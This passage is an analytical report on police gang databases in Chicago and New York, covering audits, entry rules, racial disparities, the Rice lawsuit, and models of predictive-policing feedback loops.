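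In November 2021 the City Council gave the Chicago Police Board, a civilian body, the power to remove people from the database. To appeal, people first had to find out that they were listed, which the proposed rules let them do only by going to police headquarters, one of five district stations or a city clerk's office.

By December 2022, officials had cut the old system to 35,091 people and entered 1,074 in the new one, according to WTTW News. They had been trying to verify the old data before moving it. The new system may have been small because few old labels met the new standard, or only because verification was slow. Its size is a poor estimate of the old system's error rate without a count of the entries police had checked and rejected.

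That month the department tried again to launch the new system, and the newly appointed Community Commission for Public Safety and Accountability, which has authority over some police policies, opposed it. The commission's president, Anthony Driver, said that within a month of its appointment the department had classified the order creating the database in a way that avoided the need for commission approval.

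The commission voted 5–0 on September 7, 2023 to take control of the issue, the first time it had used its policymaking power. According to the Community Commission for Public Safety and Accountability's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), Driver told the meeting that police had listed his father, who had never been involved with gangs, and had labeled between 30,000 and 70,000 minors after juvenile arrests.

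#### What police still hold

The vote ended the plan for a new gang database, though news reports described it as ending the database itself. According to the minutes, the order requires police to have a formal written policy for anything they do with gang data and to get the commission's approval for any new policy on it. The minutes include no requirement to delete old records. The order covers how police collect, use and store gang data, so they could continue handling such data with the commission's consent.

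Two months later, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Recent Developments on Chicago Police Department's Use of Gang Data* (2023) described the Gang Arrest Card as something officers had used at the time of the office's 2019 audit. Officers may have stopped filling out the cards, but that would not remove gang labels from old cards, arrest reports and the department's other systems.

Some of the information may also remain outside the department. The Illinois State Police keeps a statewide gang file, which held more than 90,000 people in 2018. WTTW News' *Illinois State Police Keeps Data on Suspected Gang Members. ICE Has Access* (June 2025) reports that Chicago police did not respond when asked whether they still sent gang data to the state system and whether old entries remained available. The state deletes gang entries after five years, according to its manual, so an entry Chicago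 police added shortly before the vote could remain until September 2028.

### New York's entry rules

New York has one central gang database. The inspector general for the NYPD, an office within the city's Department of Investigation, has audited it twice. The office began its first investigation in October 2018, after complaints from the public and elected officials, and published the results in April 2023.

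The rules the NYPD issued in 2021 gave officers two options for adding someone. Option A consisted of the two routes described earlier, the person's own admission or a reasonable belief supported by two independent sources. Under Option B, officers needed any two of six indicators:

- frequent presence at a known gang location
- possession of gang-related documents
- association with known gang members
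- social media posts with known members while holding gang paraphernalia
- scars or tattoos associated with a gang
- frequently wearing a gang's colors and using its hand signs

A 16-year-old could meet the first and third of these indicators just by living in a building where a gang gathered and having a brother who belonged to it.

Yet the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (2023) treats Option A as the weaker standard when the evidence came from social media. Option B required two indicators, while a single post containing a symbol, picture, color or phrase that a gang used could count as an admission of membership under Option A.

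In July 2023 the department responded by dropping Option B and keeping Option A. This removed the indicators most likely to catch relatives and neighbors of gang members. The department reworded the rule allowing entry based on social media, which the auditors had criticized, but kept it. The table shows how the entry rules changed.

| Route into the database | 2021 | 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
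| Admission to an officer | Enough alone | Enough alone | Enough alone |
| Social media | A post with language, symbols, pictures or colors associated with a gang | An admission, such as through language and symbols showing membership | An admission on the person's own account |
| Reasonable belief | Two independent sources | Two independent and reliable sources | Two such sources, neither of them the nominating officer, with substantive explanations |
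| Any two of six indicators | Enough alone | Removed | Removed |

The effect of the new social media wording depends on how officers interpret it. A post saying "I'm in this gang" would qualify under all three versions. A hand sign or a colored emoji would clearly qualify under the first version, but the published 2026 policy does not specify whether it still does.

Under the newer rules, a detective could also still base a "reasonable belief" on the old indicators, such as a young man's friends and usual street corner. But two sources now have to confirm the conclusion, so the quality of those sources matters more.

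### What the 2023 audit found

For its 2023 report, the inspector general's office examined a sample of 494 people whom police had added to the NYPD's gang database between 2018 and late 2022. Under NYPD policy, 179 of them (36 percent), including 38 minors, were overdue for a review. Police had reviewed another 211 people, but only 18 of those reviews were on time.

In total, about 390 reviews had come due, and police had finished fewer than 1 in 20 by the deadline. The average delay was 29 days for adults and 189 days for minors, even though minors' entries were supposed to be reviewed soonest. The software flagged entries when their reviews were due, but nothing ensured that anyone did the reviews.

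The audit also examined who approved the entries. The process was supposed to have four levels, from the nominating officer's supervisor to the supervisor of the detective who entered the name. Police followed it in most cases, but in about 10 percent the same person filled more than one role. Sometimes one officer made the nomination and then approved it twice as a supervisor.

NYPD officers had no written guidance on how much evidence they needed to meet the criteria. Only one small unit could add or remove people, but about 10,000 of the department's 33,000 uniformed officers could open the forms explaining why someone was in the database. Until late 2022, the department routinely refused to tell people whether they were listed, and disclosed the information only after they sued.

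The office found no evidence that being in the database had harmed anyone, but it gave several reasons why harm would be hard to detect. It also concluded that the NYPD's policies were generally consistent with those of other major police departments. That comparison is only mildly reassuring, because Chicago's police department, one of the country's largest, had no review or appeal process in 2019.

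#### How the NYPD responded

The NYPD accepted 11 of the office's 17 recommendations, rejected five and said it would consider one. The NYPD (2023) defended the database by saying that gang-related shootings made up 52 percent of the city's shootings in 2021 and 45 percent in 2022. Those figures show that gang violence is a large problem, but not how much the database helps reduce it.

In reply to three of the recommendations it rejected, the department said it already had a policy of periodic reviews. This did not address the audit's finding that police were missing the policy's deadlines. The department also declined to commit to a fixed rule for answering people who asked whether they were listed, and said it would continue to decide case by case.

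It agreed to notify the parents of minors within 60 days, unless that would interfere with an investigation. It also narrowed the grounds for keeping someone in the database and published the new rules in October 2023.

### What had changed by 2025

The inspector general's office reviewed the database again, using a new sample of 531 people who were in it in June 2024. The NYC Department of Investigation published the results in October 2025 and credited the NYPD with "substantial improvements". It checked eight accepted recommendations and rated four as fully implemented and four as partly implemented.

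New York officers usually wrote more detailed explanations on their forms, and when they relied on a person's own admission, they attached screenshots of the post. This makes a New York entry easier to check than a Chicago arrest card, because a later reviewer can look at the post and disagree with the officer.

Entries that relied on two sources were much weaker. Some officers had listed themselves as one of the two independent sources. In other cases the sources gave no basis for their belief, and the forms repeated stock phrases saying the person was "known to the precinct as a member" of a particular gang. Often the sources had conferred with the same field intelligence officer. If both learned of the supposed membership from that officer, the entry relied on one person's opinion.

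The department had not notified a single parent. It had assigned the task to youth coordination officers, and after the auditors raised the problem, it planned to make this the job of the detective who nominated the child. Supervisors still did not review decisions to keep people in the database or remove them, although the department had agreed in 2023 to a recommendation that they do so.

#### Reviews years late

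Reviews were later than before. Police renewed or removed at least 151 of the 531 people, or 28 percent, between 6 months and more than 60 months after the deadline. Of the 59 people in the sample who were under 18, 48 had reviews at least 6 months late.

Part of the apparent decline may come from police working through the backlog. A review already two years overdue in 2022 would appear in the later figures as a very late completed review, so clearing old cases would initially make the recorded delays longer. But the people whose reviews were late had still spent the extra time in the database.

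The NYPD blamed the delays for minors on a software vendor's coding error. If police added someone aged 16 or 17 who turned 18 before the first review, the system scheduled that review after three years instead of two. That error would delay a review by one year, so it can't explain delays of up to five years. Soon after the auditors pointed out the backlog, the department said it had fixed the error and that no review was now more than eight days late.

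#### Arrests in sealed cases

New York courts generally seal an arrest record if the case ends in dismissal or acquittal. The auditors found ten people whom police had kept in the database because of arrests that were sealed by the time of the audit. In four cases, the record was already sealed when police decided to keep the person, though the department had not yet issued a memorandum forbidding this. In the other six, courts sealed the record after that decision.

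The office rated the recommendation on sealed arrests as implemented because the new memorandum prohibited their use. It gave the same rating to the recommendation for written guidance on entry criteria, even though some officers were filling out the forms incorrectly. A recommendation can therefore be rated "implemented" when the department has issued a rule, whether or not officers follow it.

### Why the list shrank but its racial make-up barely changed

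The number of people in New York's database has fallen faster over time. The first figure below is the rounded number the chief of detectives gave the City Council in 2018. The monthly figures are calculated from the totals.

| Date | People in the database | Average net fall per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 17,500 | – |
| December 2022 | 16,141 | 25 |
| June 2024 | 13,989 | 120 |
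| October 2025 | 8,563 | 340 |

The total fell 13 percent between December 2022 and June 2024, then 39 percent by October 2025, for an overall drop of 47 percent. It fell fastest after the NYPD narrowed its grounds for renewal and while it was reviewing overdue entries, which suggests those reviews caused much of the decline. Ending Option B could also have reduced new entries.

The published totals show only the net change in the number of people listed, so they can't be used to separate these effects. At least 7,578 people left the database between December 2022 and October 2025, but the number could be much higher if police also added many new names. The inspector general asked the department to publish annual counts of people added, renewed and removed, which would make it possible to separate the effects.

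In December 2022, 98 percent of the people in the database were male, Black or Hispanic, and under 42, according to the Department of Investigation. In its 2025 update, the department said the make-up was largely unchanged and that the people listed were predominantly Black and Hispanic men aged 18 to 34.

Removing people could hardly have changed the database's racial makeup. If 98 percent of the original 16,141 people were Black or Hispanic, about 320 were not. Even if police had kept all 320 and added nobody, Black and Hispanic people would still have made up 96 percent of the 8,563 who remained. Removals have greatly reduced the number of Black and Hispanic New Yorkers in the database, but the racial proportions depend almost entirely on whom police add.

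The NYPD states in its current policy that it does not believe the database has a disparate impact on any protected group. It argues that an entry is only an investigative lead and that New York, unlike many states, does not impose longer sentences on gang members or outlaw gang membership. Both points are about how much being listed affects a person, and neither explains why nearly everyone listed is Black or Hispanic.

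The racial make-up does not prove that officers selected people unfairly, either, since gun violence is unevenly distributed. To test for bias, researchers would need to know whether police require less evidence to list a Black or Hispanic person than a white person who behaves the same way. The auditors had forms only for people police had nominated, so they had no files on white people whom officers had decided not to nominate despite similar social media posts or friends.

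### Whether a label is true

A complete file can still contain a false label. Suppose a detective attaches a screenshot of a teenager making a gang's hand sign, explains what the sign means and obtains every required signature. An auditor will find nothing wrong with the paperwork, whether the teenager is a member or was imitating a friend or a musician. An officer may also fail to write down good reasons for a correct label.

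The fall in New York's numbers suggests indirectly that the database had contained many people who, as far as police could tell, were not currently active in violence. Under the current rules, police must remove a person at the scheduled review unless he has had a qualifying arrest, is on probation or parole, or is in custody, and thousands of people evidently met none of these conditions. Some may have left a gang, some may never have belonged to one, and some may still have been members whom police had not caught doing anything.

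Researchers could test the labels more directly by giving the same evidence to two separate teams of trained analysts and counting how often they agreed. If the teams often disagreed, many entries would depend on who handled the case. To test accuracy as well as consistency, researchers could ask people with independent knowledge of a neighborhood, such as outreach workers, to assess a mixed sample of listed and unlisted people without knowing who was listed. Outreach workers might refuse, since young people would stop trusting them if they helped police verify a gang list.

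Even a well-designed test would need a definition of membership, which is difficult to set for loose groups with no initiation or list of members. In the Bronx case described earlier, federal prosecutors did not clearly state whether some defendants belonged to a gang. A precinct officer with a few photographs will often have less evidence than those prosecutors had.

### The policy of February 2026

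In January 2026, the NYPD (2026) accepted all 13 new recommendations in the inspector general's 2025 update. Its new February 4 policy put several into effect. The nominating officer can no longer serve as one of the two sources, and the sources must explain their belief. The nominating officer must notify a minor's parents, and the department will check every three months that this has happened. Every six months, it will also check whether courts have sealed arrests it used to justify renewals.

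The department accepted the inspector general's recommendation that its policy require a supervisor to approve every decision to keep someone in the database. But the published policy sets out several levels of approval for new entries and none for renewals. The department may have put the requirement in its internal memorandum, which would make it harder for the public to check whether the requirement exists.

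Staff still have to enter every name by hand. The department's removal of its statement about artificial intelligence (AI), described earlier, is not evidence that the database uses AI. But the manual-entry rule covers only the last step and would not prevent detectives from using software to find the post or photograph they attach to a nomination.

According to the policy, the database, which the company SoundThinking developed, cannot perform facial recognition, but police can run photographs from it through a separate facial recognition system.

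No outside office has yet reported on whether officers are following the 2026 rules. In its April 2026 annual report, the inspector general's office listed all 13 recommendations as "accepted in principle" and said it would assess them in its 2027 report (NYC Department of Investigation, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police*, 2026).

### Reform or abolition in New York

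Althea Stevens's City Council bill would abolish the database and stop the NYPD from recreating it under another name. It goes further than Chicago's order, which lets police propose new gang-data policies, subject to the civilian commission's approval.

Zohran Mamdani supported abolishing the database during his campaign for mayor, calling it a "vast dragnet" and saying that his administration would not use it. In November 2025, after the inspector general published the second report, he said he still had concerns. But on April 6, 2026, as mayor, he pointed to the NYPD's reforms and said their results were part of an active discussion, according to Stratman's *Mayor Mamdani steps back from pledge on total elimination of NYPD gang database*.

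His police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, had continued to defend the database. A few days before his remarks, a shooting that may have been gang-related killed a seven-month-old girl in Brooklyn, and Tisch said afterward that police would consult the database when deciding where to send officers.

The coalition campaigning to abolish the database, which includes the Legal Aid Society and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, rejects reform. Obi Afriyie, an organizer for the Legal Defense Fund, asked Amsterdam News how anyone could reform a database in which 99 percent of the people were Black or Hispanic. He also worried that keeping it would undermine outreach workers, some of them former gang members, who rely on the trust of people police may have listed.

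The reforms so far support his point about race, since they have reduced the number of people in the database without changing its racial make-up. They have done more to fix the problems the auditors found, which were mostly late reviews, inadequate explanations and missing approvals. The reforms may therefore encourage critics who think the list is carelessly kept, but they give people who oppose any such list little reason to change their minds.

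In November 2026 Mamdani acted on a different policing pledge. He announced plans to disband the Strategic Response Group, a unit known for policing protests, and backed a council bill to restrict it (Sterne and Donaldson, 2026, *Mamdani to endorse Ossé's bill to curb controversial NYPD unit*). He and Tisch had disagreed about the unit in April. Some advocates said the plan did not go far enough (Donaldson and Sterne, 2026, *Police reform advocates charge Mamdani's plan to dismantle the SRG doesn't go far enough*). Disbanding the unit would not by itself change who can be in the gang database or how long they stay there.

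## What happens to people on the lists

Whether New York should reform or abolish its gang database depends partly on how being listed affects people. The inspector general's office found no evidence in its 2023 investigation that being listed had harmed anyone. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, or S.T.O.P. (2023), a local privacy group, welcomed the investigation but condemned that finding. Nina Loshkajian, a legal fellow there, called it "preposterous" to suggest that the database might be harmless when 99 percent of the people in it were Black or Latino.

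That figure shows who would bear any harm, but not whether there is any. A more serious objection is that the office's investigation was unlikely to detect harm.

### Three explanations for the missing evidence

Community groups told the office about several people who believed the database had hurt them, and the office confirmed that three were in it. One was detained in a large-scale arrest and spent more than 18 months in jail before pleading guilty to a marijuana charge. Many of the more serious charges were dismissed. Another felt pressured by prosecutors to provide gang intelligence in exchange for a plea deal, in a case that was later dismissed. The third reported bad encounters with police. The NYC Department of Investigation said it had not determined whether being listed had affected any of the three.

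The office gave three possible reasons for finding no evidence of harm. One was that being listed causes none. Prosecutors supported this view, saying they did not base charges or plea offers on the database and could not use an entry as evidence in court. Some doubted that its information was current. But the NYPD told the same investigators that gang affiliation can inform an officer about a person's "motive, dangerousness, or potential involvement in nearby incidents". If the label helps officers in this way, it probably does so by changing how they treat the people listed. An officer who reads it that way will presumably be more suspicious or more cautious, which may sometimes be justified.

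The office also pointed out that police keep gang information in other places, including precincts. An officer who treats someone badly because of a supposed gang tie may therefore never have seen the database. This is a good reason to doubt that the database caused a particular encounter, but the encounter is no less harmful. It also complicates the case for abolition, because deleting the central list would not erase what precinct officers know or believe.

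The third explanation, secrecy, probably accounts for at least some of the missing evidence, because people who don't know they are listed can't easily connect a bad experience to the list. By August 2022 the NYPD had denied all 423 of the Legal Aid Society's appeals for database records, and only five people had gone to court to get theirs. The department began answering most requests late that year, and people have since used its answers to build a lawsuit.

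The investigation did find that fear of being listed was widespread in some communities, and the office concluded that this fear had reduced confidence in the police. This harm can also affect people who are not in the database, because until recently they had no practical way to find out whether they were listed.

### Who sees the label

During a stop, any uniformed officer can search a person's name on a department phone to see their alleged gang, without asking a supervisor. Devone Rice, Tyzjay Davis and Quamari McAllister are the plaintiffs in *Rice v. City of New York*, a lawsuit filed in April 2025. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that the department trains officers to run this search on everyone they stop or arrest.

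The table compares their allegations with the policy that the NYPD published in February 2026.

| Use of the label | Written policy | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and arrests | Being listed is not grounds for either | Officers stop listed people for minor offenses and hold them for hours to question them about other matters |
| Prosecutors | Police turn over information relevant to a criminal case | The label appears on arrest paperwork even in traffic cases |
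| Immigration authorities | Police do not share information for immigration enforcement | Police share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for criminal investigations |
| News media | Police may release information to further an investigation, publicize an unusual incident or address a community concern | News headlines featured a 16-year-old's gang label, and remain online although the charges were dismissed |
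| People removed from the list | Police systems permanently hide the past affiliation | Officers still stop some people listed as "inactive" and call them gang members |

The policy and the allegations can be compatible. The policy bars police from giving ICE information for deportation cases, but lets them confirm, during a joint gang investigation with another law enforcement agency, that someone is listed. A federal agent could learn of a label in a criminal investigation, and someone could later use it in an immigration case, when the NYPD has little control over it.

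Accounts differ on what prosecutors receive. The NYPD told the inspector general's office that, as far as it knew, no outside agency had requested or received information from the database. But the office also reported that prosecutors could get details from the database through the results of police name searches. The department may have been counting only direct requests for database records. According to the plaintiffs, the standard search report that officers give prosecutors automatically includes the gang label.

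Prosecutors' offices may also differ in how they use gang information. The inspector general's staff spoke with the district attorneys' offices in the Bronx, Queens and Staten Island, and with a task force that included prosecutors from all five boroughs. The plaintiffs' most detailed allegations are about the Manhattan district attorney's office. They allege that its training materials told prosecutors to "elevate charges" after an alleged gang member's arrest, and that the office barred people labeled as gang members from several programs offering alternatives to prosecution or jail, including one for teenagers arrested for low-level offenses.

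If a program had such a rule, its effect would be relatively easy to show. Two teenagers arrested for the same minor offense would get different treatment because police or prosecutors had labeled one of them. Lawyers could check the program's written criteria and its records of the people it turned away. They would still have to find out whether the label came from the NYPD's database or the prosecutors' own files.

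### Devone Rice and Tyzjay Davis

Rice, a 31-year-old musician and father of two, grew up in Sumner Houses, a public housing complex in Brooklyn. Police have listed him since at least 2015 as a member of "Flocka Fam 900 Sumner Houses". He says "Flocka" was the nickname of a cousin who died in 2011, and that relatives and friends use "Flocka Fam" to honor him. Some residents use "900" for a group of buildings whose numbers begin with nine. Rice denies that either name refers to a criminal group.

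He alleges that officers arrested him for jaywalking in September 2023 and held him for about five hours. Gang detectives questioned him for 10 to 15 minutes of that time, asking whether he knew particular people and had seen them recently. The charge was dismissed that December. He describes about eight similar detentions over three years, and says officers stopped and questioned him more than five times in May 2024.

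In February 2025, police stopped a car taking Rice home from a childhood friend's funeral. They took all four men to a police station and held Rice for about an hour before giving him a ticket for not wearing a seat belt. He says he was told that police had brought the men in because they were on "the Ceasefire list". Through Operation Ceasefire, the NYPD warns people it considers likely to be involved in gun violence and offers some of them services.

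That remark shows how hard it can be to trace someone's treatment to a particular list. The plaintiffs allege that police choose people for Ceasefire from the gang database, but the inspector general's office reported that police relied on local officers' knowledge instead. If the office was right, a gang label could have led to Rice's detention without the database being involved.

Davis, 27, grew up in Mariner's Harbor Houses on Staten Island. In 2019 a relative saw his photograph in a notice about members of the "Harbor Gang" on a bulletin board near the entrance to the local precinct. He says the name expresses neighborhood pride and that he has never belonged to a criminal group. The form supporting his database entry cited scars or tattoos associated with a gang, but he says he has no tattoos or distinctive scars.

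He moved to North Carolina to avoid the police and returned in February 2023 after his father died. Days before the funeral, officers pulled him over, saying he had parked illegally. They held him for hours at the precinct, where a detective asked about unrelated people and events, including a young rapper from a nearby neighborhood. The arrest paperwork called him a "known Harbor Gang Member". Police released him with a ticket for driving without a valid license.

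Police moved Davis to the inactive list in late 2023 or the first half of 2024. He alleges that in June 2024 officers followed his car as he left a community event with his newborn daughter and her mother. When he pulled over to let them pass, they arrested him, saying he had failed to signal properly, and took the car. He says they held him for about three hours and questioned him again. If officers were still acting on the old label, moving him to the inactive list had not stopped them from remembering it or finding it in other police records.

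Both men say they have changed how they live. Rice asks his mother to take his children to the playground at Sumner Houses, and he avoids lyrics that police might treat as an admission of gang membership. Davis stays home as much as possible and avoids people from the neighborhood. These alleged harms could continue even if police stopped nobody, because both men say they are trying not to give officers a reason to keep or renew the gang label.

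The lawyers also describe two teenagers whose cases reached the Civilian Complaint Review Board, the city agency that investigates complaints against police. In one case, they allege, officers admitted at a hearing that the database was a key reason they had repeatedly stopped a boy. Police had arrested him more than a dozen times before he turned 18, without a conviction. In the other case, the lawyers write, the board found that officers had engaged in racial profiling when they arrested a teenager in the database for jaywalking in 2022.

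These cases could provide better evidence than the plaintiffs' beliefs about why officers stopped them. An admission by the officers would directly connect the stops to the database. The profiling finding would be an official record of mistreatment, although officers can profile someone by race without knowing that he is in the database.

### What the judge decided

On December 29, 2025, federal judge Brian Cogan let all nine claims against the city go forward. The plaintiffs argue that the database discriminates by race, that its entry rules are too vague, and that it discourages free speech and association. They also argue that police hold listed people for unreasonably long periods. Cogan dismissed only the claims against Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch and two other officials, which he considered redundant because the city was a defendant.

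The city argued that the men could not ask for a court order against the database because any future mistreatment was speculative. It relied on *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about a driver whom police had put in a chokehold. The Court held that one past chokehold did not show that police were likely to choke him again, so he could not seek an order against the practice.

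Cogan distinguished that case because Rice and Davis had described repeated stops and an ongoing police practice. He also noted that they could not protect themselves by obeying the law, since they said officers had stopped them for lawful acts such as spitting into a trash can. He concluded that it was plausible police would continue to harm them while they were in the database.

At this stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling means that their account, if accurate, could support a case. It is not evidence that the events happened or that the database caused them.

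Cogan was skeptical that McAllister could seek a court order, because police had stopped him only twice, both times in 2017, and apparently not because he was listed. But the second stop suggests how a label might affect what happens after a stop begins. McAllister was a passenger in a company car that officers said smelled of marijuana. He alleges that they ran his name, learned that he was in the database, and then searched his pockets but not the driver's. They found a pocketknife, held him for 12 hours and charged him with possessing a weapon, a charge that was later dismissed.

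Both men were in the same car, so neither the neighborhood nor the reason for the stop can explain why police searched only McAllister. They may have searched him for another reason, such as how he behaved or what they saw in his pocket. It would take many similar incidents to rule that out.

The plaintiffs had asked to represent all Black and Latino people whom police have entered or will enter in the database. Cogan found their arguments compelling but wanted more evidence, including police records about the three men. He denied the request but allowed them to renew it after limited discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence.

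He also refused to let the men stay anonymous, because the city needed to investigate whether they were listed and what had happened to them. McAllister, an emergency medical technician with the city's fire department, had said he would hesitate to continue the case under his own name, but all three refiled under their real names in January 2026.

The city filed its answer in February. By July 11, 2026, the docket listed discovery filings, a protective order and a new schedule, but no renewed request for class certification and no decision on the merits, according to Clearinghouse's *Plantiffs 1-3 v. The City of New York*. Evidence from discovery could help answer the question the inspector general left open, although the protective order may keep some of it from the public.

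### Gang labels and immigration arrests in Chicago

In a better-documented case from Chicago, immigration officers arrested Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez at his South Side home in March 2017. His lawsuit alleged that they had entered without a warrant, injured him and targeted him because Chicago police had wrongly listed him as a gang member. In a settlement with the city that December, police acknowledged that they could not verify that he belonged to a gang. He also settled with the federal government and left detention in January 2018, after about ten months.

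The arrest and detention are documented, and the police acknowledgment makes the label hard to defend. The case settled, so no court decided how much the label contributed to the arrest. Immigration officers can also arrest someone for being in the country illegally without any gang allegation.

Chicago's Welcoming City ordinance restricted police cooperation with immigration authorities, but it made an exception for people listed as gang members in a law enforcement database. Until the City Council removed that exception in 2021, immigrants could lose the ordinance's protection because of the listing alone, without a conviction. The existence of the exception doesn't show how often police used it.

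In June 2018, community organizations and several residents filed a federal class action over the city's gang database. They argued that police labeled people arbitrarily, disproportionately targeted Black and Latino residents, and gave them no chance to contest the label. The case ended without a ruling on whether the database was lawful, so it did not establish how being listed affected people in general.

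Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago had interviewed people about their experiences for *Tracked and Targeted*, a report published earlier that year. Such interviews can reveal consequences that police records omit, but they can't show how common those consequences are, because people who have suffered from a label, or believe they have, may be more willing to talk than people who have noticed no effect.

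In November 2025, Wired reported that the Department of Homeland Security had obtained Chicago police records on about 900 people to test whether local gang intelligence could be used in a federal watchlist. The department kept the records for months after it was supposed to delete them. This improper retention is documented, but it does not establish whether federal officers treated any of those people differently because of the records.

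ICE also has access to the Illinois State Police gang file, WTTW News reported in June 2025. People in that file therefore risk immigration enforcement because of a state or local label. Showing that a label led to an arrest would require a record of a search of the file before the arrest and evidence that the result influenced the decision to arrest.

### How to measure the effect of a label

New York police officials told the City Council in February 2025 that 99 percent of people on the gang database's active list had been arrested at least once, while more than three-quarters had never been convicted of a felony. Nearly a third, roughly 4,000 people, had been arrested at least 20 times. The plaintiffs treat these numbers as evidence that police target people because they are listed.

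The frequent arrests may also have come first and brought people to the attention of the officers who nominate them for the database. Arrest totals without dates don't show which came first. The low rate of felony convictions doesn't show that the arrests were baseless, since some were for lesser offenses and prosecutors can drop cases for many reasons.

Critics have sometimes overstated these figures. The G.A.N.G.S. Coalition (2025), which campaigns to abolish the database, wrote that by the NYPD's own admission the vast majority of listed people had no involvement in gun violence. According to the plaintiffs, the February figures showed that more than two-thirds had never been suspected of committing a shooting. Up to a third therefore had been, and the figures do not account for people who had been shot.

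A useful study would begin by comparing the same people before and after police listed them. Suppose officers stop each man in a group four times a year before listing him and six times a year afterward. Being listed can't have caused the earlier stops. If stops of similar unlisted men rise from four to five a year over the same period, the best estimate is that listing adds one stop a year for each man.

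Even that estimate could be wrong, because police may list someone just after a shooting, when they would have watched him more closely anyway. The comparison group would therefore need to include people involved in similar incidents at about the same time. People whom officers nominated but reviewers rejected would be good candidates, if the department kept those records. The inspector general's office suggested tracking listed people's jobs, housing and education over time, but considered such a study beyond the scope of its report.

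Residents of the same neighborhoods may also face heavy policing whether or not they are listed. *Under the Gun Part 2* (Chaffers, 2026) covers stop-and-frisk and the gang database together, as aggressive strategies that affect the same communities. Comparing listed people with the average New Yorker would therefore mix the effect of being listed with the effect of living in a heavily policed neighborhood.

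Researchers could separate the two more precisely with records of name searches. If the police search system records the time of each search, they could match it with body-camera video of the stop and compare what officers did before and after seeing a gang label. They could also compare how long officers held people with and without labels for the same offense. McAllister's account would be one case in such a study. The method would miss officers who already knew a person by name, as Rice says some knew him.

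The software error described earlier, which delayed by a year the first reviews of people listed at 16 or 17, might offer another test. Someone listed just before his 16th birthday would have been due for review a year earlier than someone listed just after it, but the two should otherwise be very similar. If both qualified for removal, the older one would have kept his label for an extra year, and researchers could compare how police treated the two during that year. Few people were listed at that age, though, and many reviews were late anyway, so the test might only be able to detect a large effect.

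The most reliable design would be an experiment in which the search system hid gang labels in a random half of routine traffic stops for a few months, and researchers compared searches, arrests and the length of the stops. Police would probably object that hiding a label could put an officer in danger. But it could do so only if officers act differently when they see a label, and the experiment would measure that difference.

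The NYPD (2026) has agreed to publish annual counts, which will show how the list is changing but not how police treat the people on it. Braga faults critics for questioning, without rigorous evidence of their own, whether the database reduces violence. There is also no rigorous evidence about harm to listed people. Outside researchers would need the department's stop, search and database records to study either question.

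## How feedback loops arise: models and simulations

A gang list or a crime map can partly sustain itself if police act on it and then add the resulting arrests to the same records. Most research on such feedback loops uses mathematical models and simulations, which show what would happen if police, residents and software behaved in a specified way, but not whether real departments behave that way.

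### Drawing patrols from an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modeled a police department with one officer and two areas, A and B. The model represents each recorded crime as a ball in an urn, labeled with the area where the crime happened. Each day the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the area on the label. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball with the same label.

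In Ensign and colleagues' model, patrols go to each area in proportion to the crime previously discovered there, so each discovery makes another patrol there more likely. They wanted an area with 60 percent of the crime to receive 60 percent of the patrols. They also made the generous assumption that officers discover crime at its true rate in each area they visit, without any bias in whom they stop.

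#### Equal crime rates

Suppose the officer has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime on any day in either area, and the urn starts with six A balls and four B balls. On the first day, the chance of adding an A ball is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent, and the chance of adding a B ball is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percent. If the department adds a ball, it is 60 percent likely to be an A ball, the same as A's current share of the urn.

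On average, then, A will keep getting 60 percent of the patrols, although it has only half the crime. In any single run, the share moves up or down by chance, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. The share eventually settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution, a probability distribution over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, every final share is equally likely, so there is a 50 percent chance that one of the areas will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. If it starts with 600 balls for A and 400 for the other area, A's final share will almost certainly be close to 60 percent.

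When crime rates are equal, the loop tends to preserve an initial disparity without enlarging it. In the earlier example of East and West, the gap in arrests widened because the department moved officers to an area that already had patrols in proportion to its arrests. Under the urn's rule, the department would have left them where they were.

#### Unequal crime rates

Now suppose the officer has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B. The right share for B is 52.4 percent. If patrols are currently split evenly, the chance that the next ball added is a B ball is:

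(0.5 × 0.11) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.11) = 52.4%

That is above B's current share of 50 percent, so its share tends to rise. It tends to keep rising past 52.4 percent, because the probability that the next ball is a B ball stays above B's share until B has all the balls. When B has 75 percent of them, for example, that probability is 76.7 percent. Ensign and colleagues proved that, in the long run, B receives all the patrols with probability 1, whatever the urn contained at the start.

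However, the long-run outcome can take centuries to emerge when two areas have nearly equal crime. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each kind, it will typically have to grow about 70-fold before B's share reaches 60 percent. With one patrol a day, that would take more than 300 years. If B had twice as much crime as A, its share would typically reach 60 percent before the urn doubled in size. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what would happen within a few years when crime is nearly equal.

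Prediction software usually gives more weight to recent crimes, and this limited memory speeds up the process. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in the urn a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. They used estimated drug use in two parts of Oakland, California, one of which should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols assigned to that area converged to 100 percent.

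### Discounting discoveries by patrols

The urn goes wrong because it treats a discovery as evidence of crime without considering how often police looked. Let *p* be the share of patrols that go to A, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of discovering a crime during a patrol in each area. The average number of discoveries per day is then:

A: *p* × λ_A

B: (1 − *p*) × λ_B

Ensign and colleagues cancel the effect of patrols by discarding some of the discoveries at random. They keep a discovery from A with probability 1 − *p* and a discovery from B with probability *p*, which gives:

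A: *p* × λ_A × (1 − *p*)

B: (1 − *p*) × λ_B × *p*

Both lines now contain *p*(1 − *p*), so the ratio between them is λ_A to λ_B, the true ratio of crime.

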